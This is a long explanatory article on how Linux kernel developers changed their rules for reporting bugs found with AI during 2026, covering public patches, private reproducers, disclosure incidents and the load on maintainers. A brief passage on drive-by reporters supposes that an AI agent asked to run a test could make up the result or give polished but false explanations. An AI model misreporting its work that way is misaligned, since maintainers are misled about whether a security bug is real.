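Anyone who finds a kernel bug with AI now posts a patch on the public lists without saying how to exploit the bug, and sends the maintainers the full report and the reproducer in a separate private email. The May rules were different, and by September the guide contained two different instructions.

### From a public report to a public patch

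Under the May rules, the reporter wrote one public email with everything except the reproducer, which maintainers had to request.

On 8 May, the day he drafted this, Tarreau wrote in an email that there was still "a gray zone with the repros from AI tools". He noted that a reproducer should go only to the maintainers, which "requires a second message". Under the May guide, a maintainer who wanted to confirm a bug had to read the public report, ask for the reproducer and wait for a reply, which some reporters never send.

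By September the Linux kernel documentation contained both the old procedure and its replacement. The advice for human reporters still assumed that "the report will be posted to a public list" and told them to share the reproducer only on request. A few paragraphs later, AI assistants were instructed to address the patch to the maintainers and the list, but the report and reproducer to the maintainers only. A description of the bug's impact would therefore have been public if the reporter followed the advice for humans, but private if an assistant followed its own instructions.

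In November, Tarreau's rewrite applied the assistants' version to everyone who finds a bug with AI. According to Pogorelec, the reporter sends the fix and a description through the public patch process, leaves exploit details out of the commit message, and refers to the public patch in the private email. This closes the gray zone because the maintainers have the reproducer from the start and can see which patch it belongs to.

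The guide also promises that reporters who follow the procedure "will never be blamed for it". They may need that promise because people in most other projects would think it reckless to publish the fix for a serious vulnerability before any users could install it.

The new procedure gives the public less information than the old one. A sentence such as "any user can gain CAP_NET_ADMIN", which belonged in the public report under the May procedure, now belongs in the private email. Without that sentence in the public report, a distribution may have to work out from the patch how urgent the bug is.

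Publishing the patch, however, gets it tested. Several subsystems run continuous integration, which automatically builds and tests posted patches, and they hold back a fix until it passes. Sashiko, the automated reviewer, also checks posted patches. Rudra points out that a fix the reporter hands over privately skips these checks and then goes to the lists anyway. If it fails there, the developers have to repair it in public, and keeping it private has only delayed them.

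### Who receives what

The table shows the November rules for bugs that fall within the threat model.

| | Found with AI | Found without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Maintainers and public lists, immediately | Maintainers first, public lists when the fix is released |
| Report | Maintainers, privately, with a pointer to the patch | Maintainers, privately |
| Reproducer | Maintainers, privately | Maintainers, privately |
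| Security list copied on the private report? | On a first or revised report, or with two or fewer maintainers | The same |
| Security list copied on public messages? | Never | Never |

Reporters take bugs outside the threat model through the usual public process, but keep the reproducer and any exploit details private if they could affect users' security. Goodtech describes this as an explicit ban on publishing reproducers or exploits for any bug with a possible security impact. The rule applies to bugs found by hand as well as with AI.

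The rule about two or fewer maintainers protects small teams. In the notes to his May patch, Tarreau wrote that copying the security list on reports to these teams, and on reports from newcomers, should still cover "the risk of lost messages" while reducing the volume from prolific reporters. The security team makes sure the report reaches the right people and can help maintainers who have never dealt with a security bug.

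The November rule improves on the May text by counting maintainers instead of the "recipients in your message". Under the May text, a report to two maintainers needed a copy to the security list. Adding a public list, which is arguably a recipient, brought the count to three and removed that requirement.

Newcomers also copy the security list on fewer reports than before. In May they were supposed to copy it on their "first few reports". Now they copy it on the first, and again only if somebody asks them to revise a report. Suppose someone has found 20 bugs in a subsystem with five maintainers. If nobody asks for a revision, the list receives only the first report. If the 20 bugs are in drivers with one maintainer each, it receives all 20 reports.

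Reporters may also involve the security team when they need help judging a bug's impact. If a report gets no reply for a week, the reporter can resend it in plain text without attachments and copy the security team. The reporter should say that it is a resend.

The November procedure splits the report of an AI-found bug into a public part and a private part. The private part can end up on the security list, which Tarreau had wanted to avoid in May. But the procedure removes the contradiction in the May text between treating these bugs as public and copying a private list, because the copying rule now applies only to the private email.

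### One invented bug under the November rules

In the invented examplenet bug described earlier, a locking error lets any local user hang the machine. The reporter found it with an AI tool, has never reported a kernel bug, and has a tested fix. The module has two maintainers.

The reporter first posts the patch:

```
To: both examplenet maintainers
Cc: the public networking list
Subject: [PATCH] examplenet: take socket locks in a fixed order

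examplenet_pair() can take two socket locks in either order.
Always take the lock of the older socket first.

Fixes: (the commit that introduced the error)
Assisted-by: (the AI tool)
Signed-off-by: (the reporter)
```

The message explains to a reviewer what is wrong with the code and how the patch corrects it. It leaves out who can trigger the error and how. The reporter does not copy the security list, because the message is public.

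Then comes the private email, which links to the patch in the list's public archive:

```
To: both examplenet maintainers
Cc: security@kernel.org
Subject: examplenet: any local user can hang the machine

This patch fixes the bug: (link to the public message)

Affected: v6.12 to v7.4-rc5 (both tested)
Impact: a user without any capabilities can hang the machine
Conditions: CONFIG_EXAMPLENET=y, two or more processors
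Reproducer: 40 lines of C at the end of this message
```

The reporter copies the security list because this is a first report and because there are only two maintainers, either of which would be reason enough.

Suppose the automatic tests now find that the patch does not compile for one type of processor. The reporter posts a corrected version on the public list, where anyone can comment on it. Meanwhile, a maintainer runs the reproducer, sees the machine hang, applies the patch and runs the reproducer again. The maintainer asks any questions about the reproducer in the private thread. Once the patch is ready, the maintainer accepts it without an embargo because, according to the guide, developers release fixes for publicly known bugs immediately.

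The reporter may have found four more bugs in the meantime, but has to hold them back until somebody confirms that the first report is in good shape.

The example only works if the reporter has a patch. A reporter without one has nothing to send through the public patch process and presumably sends only the private email. Other people who find the same bug then cannot see that someone has already reported it. This may be uncommon, since the guide asks AI users for a fix.

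### "Treat it as public" and "report privately"

In the May guide, the rule that AI-found bugs are public came just before the advice to report doubtful cases privately, so a cautious reporter could easily have thought both applied.

Suppose an AI tool found an error that might let one user read a little of another's data, and the reporter couldn't tell how serious it was. The rule on AI took precedence, so the report had to go to a public list. Many people would sensibly have reported it privately instead, because they could correct that mistake by making the report public later.

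The November procedure mostly solves this problem because the maintainers get a private report in either case. The reporter can let them judge the severity and leave it out of the commit message.

It is not entirely clear whether a reporter should publish the patch when AI played only a small part in finding the bug, since the patch may then reveal a bug that nobody else knows about. Asking the maintainers privately first would delay publication by a day or two, which seems reasonable when the bug looks serious.

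### How much does an unexplained fix hide?

Dirty Frag is the best test so far, because Hyunwoo Kim, who discovered it, reported it in nearly the form the guide now prescribes. On 29 and 30 April, Kim explained both flaws privately to the kernel's maintainers and sent patches for them to netdev, the public networking list, according to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026).

That lasted until 7 May, when the embargo broke. Kim had sent the details and the exploit to the distributions' private list only that day, so the distributions had less than a day's private notice.

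People disagreed about whether anyone had broken the embargo. SiCk, who published one of the exploits, called it an "n-day from public commit, not embargo break" in the subject line of an email to oss-security. An n-day is a bug whose fix or description is already public. Open Source For You's *Public Linux Code Commits Trigger Early Dirty Frag Disclosure* described the embargo as broken but quoted SiCk's defence that "Anyone can read code commits". SiCk is right in the narrow sense that someone who never agreed to an embargo cannot break it.

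The patches protected users from every reader for at most a week, and possibly less, because someone else may have understood them sooner and kept quiet.

Most fixes probably attract less attention than these did. An attacker without a hint like Copy Fail has to search every change. Version 2.6.38 had more than 9,500 patches, or about 135 a day if its development took ten weeks. If a model wrongly flags one ordinary patch in 20 as a security fix, the attacker has about seven false alarms to examine each day. That is a nuisance for one person, but a well-funded group could manage it, and a better model would produce fewer false alarms.

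An attacker might also look first at patches with both a Fixes tag and an Assisted-by tag, especially those from first-time contributors. Many harmless patches fit that description too, so the tags would only narrow the search.

A reporter who withholds the explanation as well as the reproducer still slows attackers down, because they must also work out how to reach the faulty code and whether an ordinary user can reach it.

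jefftk sees Dirty Frag as a collision between the custom of keeping a bug secret until there is a fix and the kernel developers' habit of fixing security bugs in public without comment. Kim's report followed both customs, and they worked badly together. For a week, attackers could read the patches while the distributions had not been told what they were for. The November procedure drops the embargo for AI-found bugs, so at least nobody delays the release of a fix that attackers can already read. The distributions still get no explanation.

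### Names and websites

Some researchers give a bug a memorable name, a logo or a website. In Minneapolis, Hohndel criticised people who announce such a bug before contacting the maintainers.

Dirty Frag had a name and a website too, but his complaint does not apply to it, because Kim had contacted the maintainers a week before the announcement. In the thread under Tarreau's patch, Peisach complained that people had publicised the bug before there was a patch. He was only partly right, because Kim had sent patches for both flaws to the networking list, though one still had no fix in the kernel on 8 May. Tarreau replied to Peisach that this was "really not how it works nor how it worked", and did not explain further.

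Naming a bug helps administrators as well as attackers. People who run servers are more likely to hear about "Dirty Frag" than about one of that day's 135 patches, and they can then look for an update. If there is no update yet, the publicity helps them much less. They may be able to switch off the affected part of the kernel, as some did with Dirty Frag, but attackers now know where to look. Hohndel's objection is strongest in that situation, because maintainers who first hear of a bug from its website have had no chance to prepare a fix.

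### The Zero Day Initiative's six reports

In October 2026 the Zero Day Initiative, an experienced reporter, published much more than the guide allows, apparently by mistake. It is a programme of the security company Trend Micro that buys vulnerabilities from researchers and reports them to the developers. On 20 and 21 October it sent six reports to maintainers and public mailing lists, five about the kernel and one about ConnMan, a separate program that manages network connections.

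Slashdot's *Several Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities Accidentally Posted To Public Kernel Mailing List* (2026) relayed Phoronix's view that the public posting "seemingly was a mistake". Kroah-Hartman had replied to each report with surprise, asking about its submission to a public list, but his replies don't explain how it happened. One possible cause is a missing option in the get_maintainer.pl command, the accident Shepherd had warned of in May.

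One report included a working exploit that lets an ordinary user become root, and no fix had yet been merged. TuxCare, a company that supports Linux systems, ran the exploit successfully on versions of AlmaLinux, CloudLinux, Debian and Ubuntu, according to Mascellino. That bug had a severity score of 7.8 out of 10, while two other kernel bugs scored 9.0. The security company Sysdig advised administrators to set priorities by the components they run, because a high score matters little on a machine that doesn't use the faulty part.

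Nobody had reported any attacks by 24 October, when Sysdig published its analysis. That was only three or four days after the postings, and several of the bugs still had no fix in a released kernel. AlmaLinux was testing corrected kernels by 23 October but had not yet released them for general use.

The incident gives some support to the developers' view of secrecy. Another source had privately reported the bug with the exploit a week earlier, so at least two parties knew about it before it became public. No fix had been merged in that week. A patch for one of the bugs with a score of 9.0 was waiting in code intended for Linux 7.5, and Slashdot expected the developers to bring it forward. However, neither account mentions AI, so the coincidence is weak evidence of how often people using AI find the same bug.

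The bug with the exploit was in code that the Dirty Frag fix had missed. Researchers often look for similar mistakes near a famous bug, which may explain why two of them found this one.

None of the rules would have allowed the exploit on a public list, whether or not the finder had used AI.

The November procedure might make this kind of accident more likely, because the reporter now sends two emails with overlapping recipients for every AI-found bug. Mixing up the addresses would publish the reproducer. AI assistants must prepare the address list, but that helps only if the reporter copies it correctly.

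## What happens to a report when its sender does not answer questions?

Developers will most likely drop a security report if its sender does not answer their questions within seven days. Rudra reported that Tarreau added this limit to the reporting guide in November 2026. A looser version of the rule had been in the guide since August 2025, months before the surge in AI-assisted reports. Torvalds described a similar practice in Minneapolis, saying that the project gives drive-by reports low priority.

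### Two ways to be a drive-by reporter

A drive-by report is one whose sender does not understand it or does not answer developers' questions about it. The term is informal, and the guide did not use it as of September. Torvalds gave it two meanings within three days.

In his post of 17 May, which Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* quotes at length, Torvalds describes a drive-by reporter as someone who sends something random "with no real understanding". In Minneapolis, he described one as somebody who will not even answer questions, though that explanation may be a journalist's paraphrase. The difference matters for triage because an experienced developer may spot a lack of understanding on first reading, but can only discover that a sender won't answer by writing back and waiting.

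Either fault can occur without the other. Suppose a researcher at a security company spends two weeks on a file-system bug and sends a short, correct report with a reproducer. The next day the company moves the researcher to another project, and nobody reads the mailbox the report came from. The maintainer will never get an answer, even though the sender understood the bug.

Suppose somebody else runs an AI tool overnight, emails its output to the maintainers, and answers their questions by pasting each one into a chatbot and sending back what it writes. The replies arrive within minutes and sound confident, but the sender doesn't know which are true.

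Either fault can occur without AI, and a report with either one can still describe a real and dangerous bug. Developers therefore cannot simply delete all drive-by reports.

### What developers need to ask

According to the Linux kernel documentation, developers "almost always" need more information than the first email contains. They ask the reporter to try other kernel versions, change configuration options, check a mitigation (a way for users to protect themselves until they install the fix) or test a patch. Often only the reporter has a machine on which the bug has already appeared.

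Suppose the maintainer runs the reproducer for the invented examplenet bug from the earlier sections and nothing happens. The reporter could probably explain this in ten minutes by sending the configuration file. If the reporter doesn't reply, the maintainer has to guess. Trying three kernel versions with two configurations each on two kinds of processor takes 12 tests, or four hours at 20 minutes per test. If the machine never hangs, the maintainer still doesn't know whether the bug is imaginary or an untested combination would have triggered it.

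A sender who doesn't reply can also delay a finished fix. If a bug appears only with a particular network card and the reporter is the only person in the conversation who has one, nobody else there can test the patch. The maintainer must then find someone else with the card, merge the patch untested, or leave the bug unfixed.

### From "promptly" to seven days

Tarreau (2025) proposed the original rule on 14 August 2025 in a ten-line patch, *Documentation: clarify the expected collaboration with security bugs reporters*. He wrote that some reports lacked any explanation and others were AI output that nobody had verified. Sometimes it was difficult to talk with "an invisible reporter belonging to an opaque team", a description that seems to fit a company better than a beginner using a chatbot. He thought such cases were still rare but had become steadily more common over the years.

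Kees Cook reviewed the patch and Kroah-Hartman signed off on it. The Linux kernel documentation's change history dates it to 17 August, three days after Tarreau posted it.

The new paragraph told reporters to make sure, before writing to the security team, that they would be available to explain and discuss their findings and run more tests. It also introduced the warning that developers may abandon a report if its sender does not respond promptly or cannot discuss it. Torvalds later called both of these faults drive-by. The warning was therefore not a response to the overload of spring 2026.

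"Promptly" was open to interpretation. A hobbyist bug hunter may answer email only at weekends, and by then a triager could have dozens of newer reports. The November rewrite removed the ambiguity by giving a number.

Accounts differ on how strict the new rule is. Goodtech says a report is automatically abandoned if its sender does not answer questions, while Rudra writes that developers will "most likely" drop it. Rudra's version is more plausible because reports are emails, not tickets that a tracking system closes on a timer. A person has to decide to stop working on a report and can presumably make an exception for a dangerous bug.

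The guide now uses seven days for three different purposes, which are easy to mix up:

| Period | When it starts | What happens after seven days |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | When developers ask the reporter something | They will most likely drop the report |
| Waiting for a first reply | When the reporter sends the report | The reporter may send it again and copy the security team |
| Usual maximum embargo | When a robust fix exists | Developers publish the fix |

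A reporter who doesn't reply for a week may have their report dropped, while a maintainer who takes that long gets a reminder. It is reasonable to ask more of the reporter, because a maintainer may have many reports open at once and most reporters have only a few. But the rule is harsh on a reporter who has waited two weeks for a first question and then goes on holiday.

### What dropping a report does to the bug

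Developers who drop a report can still fix the bug themselves. If they don't, the consequences depend on where the sender reported it.

A bug found without AI goes to the maintainers in private, often with the security list copied. The security team keeps everything on that list permanently confidential, so no outsider can see an abandoned report and take over the work. The bug then stays in the kernel until somebody else finds it or a developer returns to the old email.

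The November procedure for AI-found bugs makes an unresponsive sender less of a problem. The patch is already on a public list, where another developer can correct and resubmit it. The maintainers also have the reproducer, so they can test the corrected version without the sender.

### Why a newcomer sends one report first

Under the rules, newcomers send a single report and wait until somebody confirms that it is in good shape. This also shows the security team whether they read their email. In the made-up example from the section on overload, each report took the team half an hour. The team might spend ten hours on twenty reports from one person's AI tool before discovering that the sender never replies, but it would spend only half an hour on a single trial report.

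Tarreau had some reason to think a trial report would help people improve. In the thread *Documentation: insist on the plain-text requirement for security reports*, Tarreau (2025) wrote that most returning senders try to do better after the team's feedback. Similarly, in his experience, most reporters were willing to supply patches when asked.

His remark about returning senders is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because the average leaves out people who send one bad report and disappear. The feedback works on senders who read it, and the rule is partly meant to limit the damage from those who don't.

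The rule also gives the developers the new task of writing the confirmation. The newcomer's other findings have to wait for it, so it makes sense to send the most dangerous finding first, though a newcomer may not be able to tell which one that is.

### Sashiko reviews patches, not people

Torvalds mentioned tools for pushing drive-by reports down the queue, but Sashiko, the automated reviewer he named, reviews posted patches instead.

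In the examplenet case, Sashiko might review the public patch and flag a code path that may not release a lock. The reporter sends the impact and the reproducer only to people, in a private email. A program that reads the public lists has no access to the maintainer's private questions and cannot track how long they go unanswered.

Its questions may still expose a drive-by reporter. Somebody who doesn't understand the patch can't correct it or explain why the lock is safe, so they will say nothing or post a worse version. But a human has to notice this and decide what to do about it.

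The guide also refers reporters to a public repository called kres for a more detailed version of the procedure AI assistants should follow when preparing reports and fixes. Neither the guide nor the accounts of the Minneapolis session describe software that ranks senders by how well they answer, so the low priority most likely comes from busy developers' habit of first answering the people who reply.

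The rule depends on both the time since the reporter's last email and the quality of the answer. A script could easily count the days if the security team gave it access to the team's private mail, but judging whether the answer was any good is much harder to automate.

### Whom the rule could misjudge

The strongest objection is that **a silent sender may have found a serious bug**, which attackers could exploit whether or not the sender answers questions. If developers put the email at the bottom of the pile, they may leave users exposed to a bug they have been told about.

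A sender's silence matters less when the report is good enough to need few questions. In the notes to an April patch, Tarreau explained that he was listing the required contents so that reporters would write reports "which do not require round trips". If the email contains exact versions, a working reproducer and a tested fix, the maintainer can often finish the job alone and has no good reason to drop the report over a week's silence.

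Somebody else may report the same bug and answer questions about it, but Tarreau's count of duplicates implies that most bugs were reported by only one person.

Pogorelec notes that the developers still welcome borderline reports. Rereading an unanswered report for signs of danger before dropping it would be consistent with this, but the guide did not require it as of September.

A sender who forwards a chatbot's answers unread causes the opposite problem. The chatbot can reply within seconds, so the seven-day deadline doesn't stop such a sender. Tarreau's older condition, that reporters must be able to discuss their findings effectively, is meant for these people but is hard to apply by email. A maintainer who asks "why does this happen?" may get a polished but false explanation.

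Asking for a test is safer. A maintainer could send a patch that prints an extra line to the kernel's log, ask the reporter to run the reproducer again, and compare the result with what the code should print. An AI agent may be able to run that test too. If it reports the real result, the maintainer gets the information and has little reason to mind that the sender learned nothing. But if it makes up the result, somebody has to understand enough to notice. The developers therefore want a human to review what an assistant prepares and to send it personally, but a maintainer can't see whether this happened.

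**Newcomers and people who write little English** may be mistaken for drive-by reporters. A beginner may not know how to build a kernel with a different option and may be too embarrassed to say so. Someone who translates emails with a chatbot may send the kind of text that developers have learned to distrust. Reports have improved since 2025, but a maintainer who learned to distrust such text then may still do so.

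The required contents help here, because version numbers, log lines and source code don't depend on good English. Seven days is also long enough to translate a short email and run a test. Kernel developers could help a little more by asking for one specific thing at a time and giving the exact command to run. A beginner can answer that more easily than a general request for details.

Some reporters will not answer because they never saw the question. In the notes to an April patch, Tarreau worried that maintainers would miss reports because of "spam, vacation etc", and reporters can miss questions for the same reasons. The guide suggests that reporters send the report to themselves first if in doubt, but a maintainer's question may still land in their spam folder. Sending one reminder before dropping a report would take a minute and catch many of these cases.

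### Burnout and smaller projects

Even an imperfect rule may help maintainers decide when to stop working on a report. After Kroah-Hartman remarked in 2025 that few people seemed to read the guide, Tarreau answered that "at least it gives us a place to point to". A written limit lets a conscientious maintainer close a hopeless report on the eighth day without feeling negligent, when they might otherwise keep returning to it for weeks in case there is something in it.

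Torvalds warned that maintainers may burn out if a project manages the influx of reports badly. He was speaking about the kernel, which has roughly 1,000 maintainers and a separate team for security reports. Many smaller projects have one or two people, who would have to triage the report, write the fix and answer the reporter themselves.

Suppose one volunteer has five hours a week for such a project. If the project receives a tenth as many reports as the kernel's security list was getting in early 2026, it gets three to seven a week. Reading and answering them at half an hour each takes about a third to two thirds of the volunteer's time. If one sender doesn't answer questions and the volunteer spends four hours on fruitless testing as a result, that uses most of the week's five hours.

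Small projects can easily copy the kernel's rules, since a response limit takes one sentence in a text file. *Handling vulnerability reports* (2026), from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts open-source projects for cloud computing, gives similar basic advice. It recommends that projects explain in README.md and SECURITY.md where to send reports, and that they first check whether a report describes a real vulnerability. However, small projects cannot copy the kernel's division of labour, in which one group can forward a report to another.

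The curl project, which develops a widely used program for transferring data, used to pay a bounty for valid vulnerability reports. In January 2026 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, announced that it would stop the payments at the end of that month to remove an incentive for badly researched reports. Discouraging these reports before they are sent saves the triager even the first reading, which a response limit cannot do. Ending the bounty may also put off skilled researchers who would have answered every question.

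In 2025, Tarreau complained about people "seeking a CVE number" who had not read what their AI tool produced. The kernel's developers would find it harder to remove that reward. The kernel's CVE team assigns numbers so freely that a sender can stop replying after the first email and still get one, provided that a maintainer does the rest of the work.

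## Did the changes relieve the security list?

Nobody on the security team seems to have published a count of reports, duplicates or working hours since the May rules, so outsiders cannot tell how much the changes helped. Remarks by Kroah-Hartman and Tarreau suggest that the list was still busy in August and a fair number of reporters still had not read the guide in November.

| Change | Load it should remove | Evidence since |
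|---|---|---|
| Required contents and instructions for finding maintainers (April) | Requests for missing details, forwarding | Some reporters still had not read the guide in November |
| Fewer copies to the list (May) | Reports that maintainers can handle alone | No published count |
| Threat model (May) | Ordinary bugs sent as security bugs | The November guide still describes most reports as ordinary bugs |
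| AI-found bugs are public (May) | Duplicates, private coordination | Near-identical reports were still very frequent in August |
| Short, tested AI-assisted reports with a fix (May) | Long or false reports | The team was using the fix as a filter in August, with no published results |
| Trial reports, seven-day limit, fewer pages listing the address (November) | Batches from newcomers, silent senders, people who never saw the guide | Too recent to judge |

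These reductions overlap, because one report can describe an ordinary bug and also come from an AI tool. If 60 of 100 reports describe ordinary bugs, 70 describe bugs found with AI, and 50 do both, the threat model and the rule on AI would together keep 80 reports off the list, not 130. Even with weekly totals, it would be hard to tell which change removed which reports, because four of the changes arrived together in May.

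### Less email or less work?

A quieter security list does not necessarily mean less work for the project. Suppose a subsystem's maintainers get ten reports of AI-found bugs a week, and every reporter copies the security list. If eight of the reporters are experienced and stop copying the list, it gets two reports instead of ten, but the maintainers still get all ten. Under the November procedure, each reporter also posts a patch, so the maintainers now receive 20 messages a week.

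The changes eliminate some of the security team's work. Tarreau estimated that forwarding reports and the related emails took up 80 percent of the team's effort, and reports sent directly to the right maintainer don't need forwarding. A public patch can also prevent a duplicate report if the next person to find the bug searches the archive before writing. But checking that a bug exists, reviewing the fix and running the reproducer take as long as before.

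The networking maintainers were still struggling two months after the May rules. In the abstract of his July keynote, Kroah-Hartman promised them a few ideas for reducing their load and asked what the security team could do better.

Jakub Kicinski, one of those maintainers, wrote "We are completely overwhelmed" when he asked Torvalds to merge the networking changes for Linux 7.3. He estimated that a third to a half of 648 patches were low-priority fixes, clean-ups or clarifications driven by AI. That is 216 to 324 patches, or about three to six a day over a development cycle of eight or nine weeks.

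Kicinski was writing about patches in net-next, the branch that collects networking changes for the next kernel version. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* quoted him on 1 September and blamed "CVE finds" in its headline, but urgent fixes normally go through a different branch, so his complaint is very weak evidence about the private list. It does show that the people who now receive security reports directly were already short of time.

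*OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes a mid-October run in which OpenAI's agents exploited 948 distinct kernel flaws to gain root access from an ordinary user account, and wrote a patch for each. At its earlier rate of five to ten reports a day, the security list would have taken 95 to 190 days to receive that many.

If OpenAI reported all of them under the November procedure, maintainers would get 948 private reports and 948 public patches. The security list would get only the first report, any that OpenAI had to revise, and those for code with one or two maintainers. The batch might add little to the list's workload even if it kept maintainers busy for months.

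### What the developers have said since May

The last published figure for the list dates from 8 May, when Tarreau estimated that it received about one duplicate report a day. In September, TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) still used his March estimate of the number of reports.

The most useful account since then is *L'efficacité des LLMs pour la recherche de vulnérabilités* (Samuel, 2026), on the French site LinuxFr.org. It summarises a talk that Kroah-Hartman gave at a conference in South Korea on 11 August. Kroah-Hartman said that the developers were receiving significantly more vulnerability reports than before, and that very similar ones often arrived at almost the same time.

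This is a listener's summary, and "before" could mean 2024, last winter or the month before the rules changed. Even if reports had fallen from 50 a week to 30 since May, Kroah-Hartman could truthfully have said there were significantly more than in 2024, when the list received two or three a week. The summary is better evidence that duplicates were still common three months after the developers declared AI-found bugs public.

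Duplicates were never likely to stop that quickly, because the rule does not prevent people with similar tools from finding the same bug.

Samuel also reports that the developers filtered out false positives by asking for a fix as well as a report. This probably discourages people who only want to forward a tool's output. However, a model that reports a nonexistent bug can also generate a plausible fix for it, so the filter depends on the sender testing the fix or a maintainer recognizing that the bug isn't real.

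In his slides for the talk, Kroah-Hartman listed four ways the security team had adapted. Three were changes to the documentation: the threat model, the requirement to copy maintainers, and the request for an initial patch. The other was funding for a full-time developer to help with the security list. He did not name the developer or the funder, or give results for any of the four.

The funding makes later evidence harder to interpret, because a full-time helper could let the team answer reports faster even if just as many arrived. The need for a helper also suggests that the new rules had not been enough by themselves, though the project may have arranged the funding before anyone could see the rules' effect.

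Kroah-Hartman spoke again in September at Kernel Recipes, a conference in Paris. In a post on 22 September, Kernel Recipes (2026) gave his main point as "DON'T PANIC" and mentioned ten fixed bugs and an hour of kernel development. The post contains no figures for private reports.

Two weeks later, developers met in Prague for the Linux Plumbers Conference, where Yuan Tan was due to speak about sorting bug reports. Tan wrote in an abstract (Linux Plumbers Conference, 2026) that some reports were duplicates or false positives, that findings were increasingly scattered across tools and workflows, and that maintainers "still need to determine what is real, what matters". Tarreau had complained about much the same job in spring, although Tan was writing about kernel bug reports generally.

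The security team could publish weekly totals without revealing any bugs. The share of reports that arrive without the right maintainers copied would be more informative than the number of reports, since it should not rise just because more people are looking for bugs. If that share fell after April, it would be fairly good evidence that the instructions for finding maintainers had worked.

### Why CVE counts do not measure the list

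The best-known figures since May are for CVEs. According to TechSpot, Kroah-Hartman's chart showed that the number of CVEs per kernel version had risen by September from about 500 before 7.0 to more than 1,500 for 7.2. The "nearly 2,000" in headlines was a projection for version 7.3.

The number of CVEs tripled, but the number of emails to the security list may not have. A bug can get a CVE without a private report, and duplicate or false reports take up the team's time without getting CVEs of their own.

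Suppose the security list receives 40 reports in one week, of which 10 are false, 10 are duplicates and 20 describe real vulnerabilities. The developers fix the real ones and assign 20 CVEs. If the new rules later stopped all the false reports and duplicates, the list would receive only 20 reports, but the chart would still show 20 CVEs. The number of CVEs could also rise by hundreds with hardly any email to the security list if OpenAI's 948 patches went straight to the public lists.

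The CVE count also depends on the counting method. In other slides, Kroah-Hartman gave a rate of 100 CVEs a week for 2025, with a new kernel version every eight or nine weeks. That works out at 800 to 900 per version, well above the 500 or so in the chart. One possible reason is that the weekly rate includes CVEs for older fixes, while the chart counts only bugs fixed in a particular version.

Part of the CVE flood is older than the AI surge. In February 2024 the kernel project became a CVE Numbering Authority, which allows it to assign its own CVEs. *Kernel CVEs at AWS Scale* (Johnson and Bouron, 2026) dates the flood from that point. Johnson and Bouron work for Amazon Web Services, which maintains its own kernels, and their abstract describes two years of dealing with the flood. Becoming a Numbering Authority explains why the number of CVEs was already high in 2025, but not why it tripled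 in 2026, when the project had been assigning its own CVEs for two years.

According to TechSpot, the vast majority of the recent CVEs are also low-priority or affect obsolete drivers and features that the developers no longer recommend. Under the guide, many such bugs do not belong on the private list, so a reporter who follows it can add to the CVE count without writing to the security team.

### Canonical's two-week updates

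Linux distributions have to deal with all these CVEs, wherever people reported the bugs. In September Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, announced that it would release kernel updates on a single two-week cycle. On its blog, quoted in Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026), Canonical said the number of CVEs is growing because AI has automated much of the search for bugs and because the kernel project assigns CVEs very freely.

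According to Ubuntu's *About kernel stable release updates (SRU)*, security updates already followed a two-week schedule under the "4/2" cycle that began in August 2023, while regular updates came every four weeks. The new cycle therefore mainly speeds up fixes that used to wait for the regular update. If those fixes become ready at random times, their average wait for the next release falls from two weeks to one.

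Canonical also wants to give users a safe workaround within 24 to 48 hours of a bug's public disclosure, before the patch is ready. If there is no safe workaround, it plans to say so and suggest general ways to protect the system. This may be difficult under the kernel's November procedure, in which a patch appears in public without an explanation of how to exploit the bug. If Canonical doesn't recognise the patch as a security fix, it may start counting the 48 hours well after an attacker has understood the bug.

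Canonical was responding to published CVEs and would have had the same reason to speed up if the private security list had been empty, so none of this is evidence about the list.

### A better sign from BPF

The most encouraging evidence came in November from BPF, a subsystem that lets the kernel run small user-supplied programs after checking that they are safe. When Torvalds announced Linux 7.4-rc2 on 8 November, he said that BPF's maintainer, Alexei Starovoitov, had told him developers were fixing bugs there faster than new reports arrived. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026) quotes Torvalds as saying that most other areas had probably not reached that point, but that "we *may* be starting to see the tide starting to turn".

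Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* took this to mean that the flood of AI bug reports might be settling. The BPF figures don't establish this, because a backlog can shrink while new reports keep arriving at the same rate. For example, a subsystem with 200 open reports that receives 20 new ones a week and closes 25 would clear its backlog in 40 weeks, but its maintainers would still be receiving 20 reports a week and working harder than before.

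A higher number of fixes doesn't prove that the backlog is shrinking, because people also use AI to fix bugs that nobody has reported. These fixes add to the total without closing an old report. Starovoitov presumably knows whether his own backlog is shrinking, but outsiders would need the number of open reports to check.

Torvalds also wrote that AI had driven much of the fixing and he would stop mentioning it because "we can just take it for granted". He did not say how many of the patches involved AI. The number of patches in this version is an especially poor guide to AI's role, because the version before it was the largest first release candidate in the kernel's history, and much of its size came from Coccinelle, a tool that automatically makes the same edit in many files.

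BPF may have reached this point for reasons unrelated to the reporting rules, such as better tools for writing fixes. Still, it is the only part of the kernel for which a maintainer has said anything similar. In March, Tarreau hoped that the surge would pass once developers had worked through the old bugs, and this looks most plausible for BPF.

### Six months of small corrections

In May, Tarreau planned to improve the guide in small steps and observe the effects. He has not published a list of those effects, but the rewrite Torvalds merged for 7.4-rc5 gives some idea of what went wrong.

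One problem, according to Rudra, was that six months of small edits had left the guide inconsistent. Some misdirected reports may therefore have come from people who read it in September and tried to follow it.

The other problem was that people could find the security list without finding the guide, because two other kernel documents gave the list's address until November. Tarreau suspected that this was why so many reporters had not read the guide. If so, the April and May rules could not have improved their reports.

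If Tarreau is right, fewer such reports should arrive over the next few months, now that the address is gone from both documents. The effect may be slow, since old copies of those pages remain online and an AI tool may have learned the address from its training data. Rudra expects that it will take a few more kernel releases to see how well the rewrite works. Three releases, at eight or nine weeks each, would take about half a year.

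The other new rules also suggest that the list was still busy. The developers had little reason to make newcomers wait after one report unless some of them were sending many. Six months after Tarreau added a threat model, the guide still describes most reports as ordinary bugs from people who do not know it. He may have left an old description in place without checking whether it was still accurate, though, which weakens this evidence.

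The developers also kept the rule on AI-found bugs, but they think it speeds up fixes as well, so their decision to keep it does not show how much email it has saved.

### What else changed during 2026

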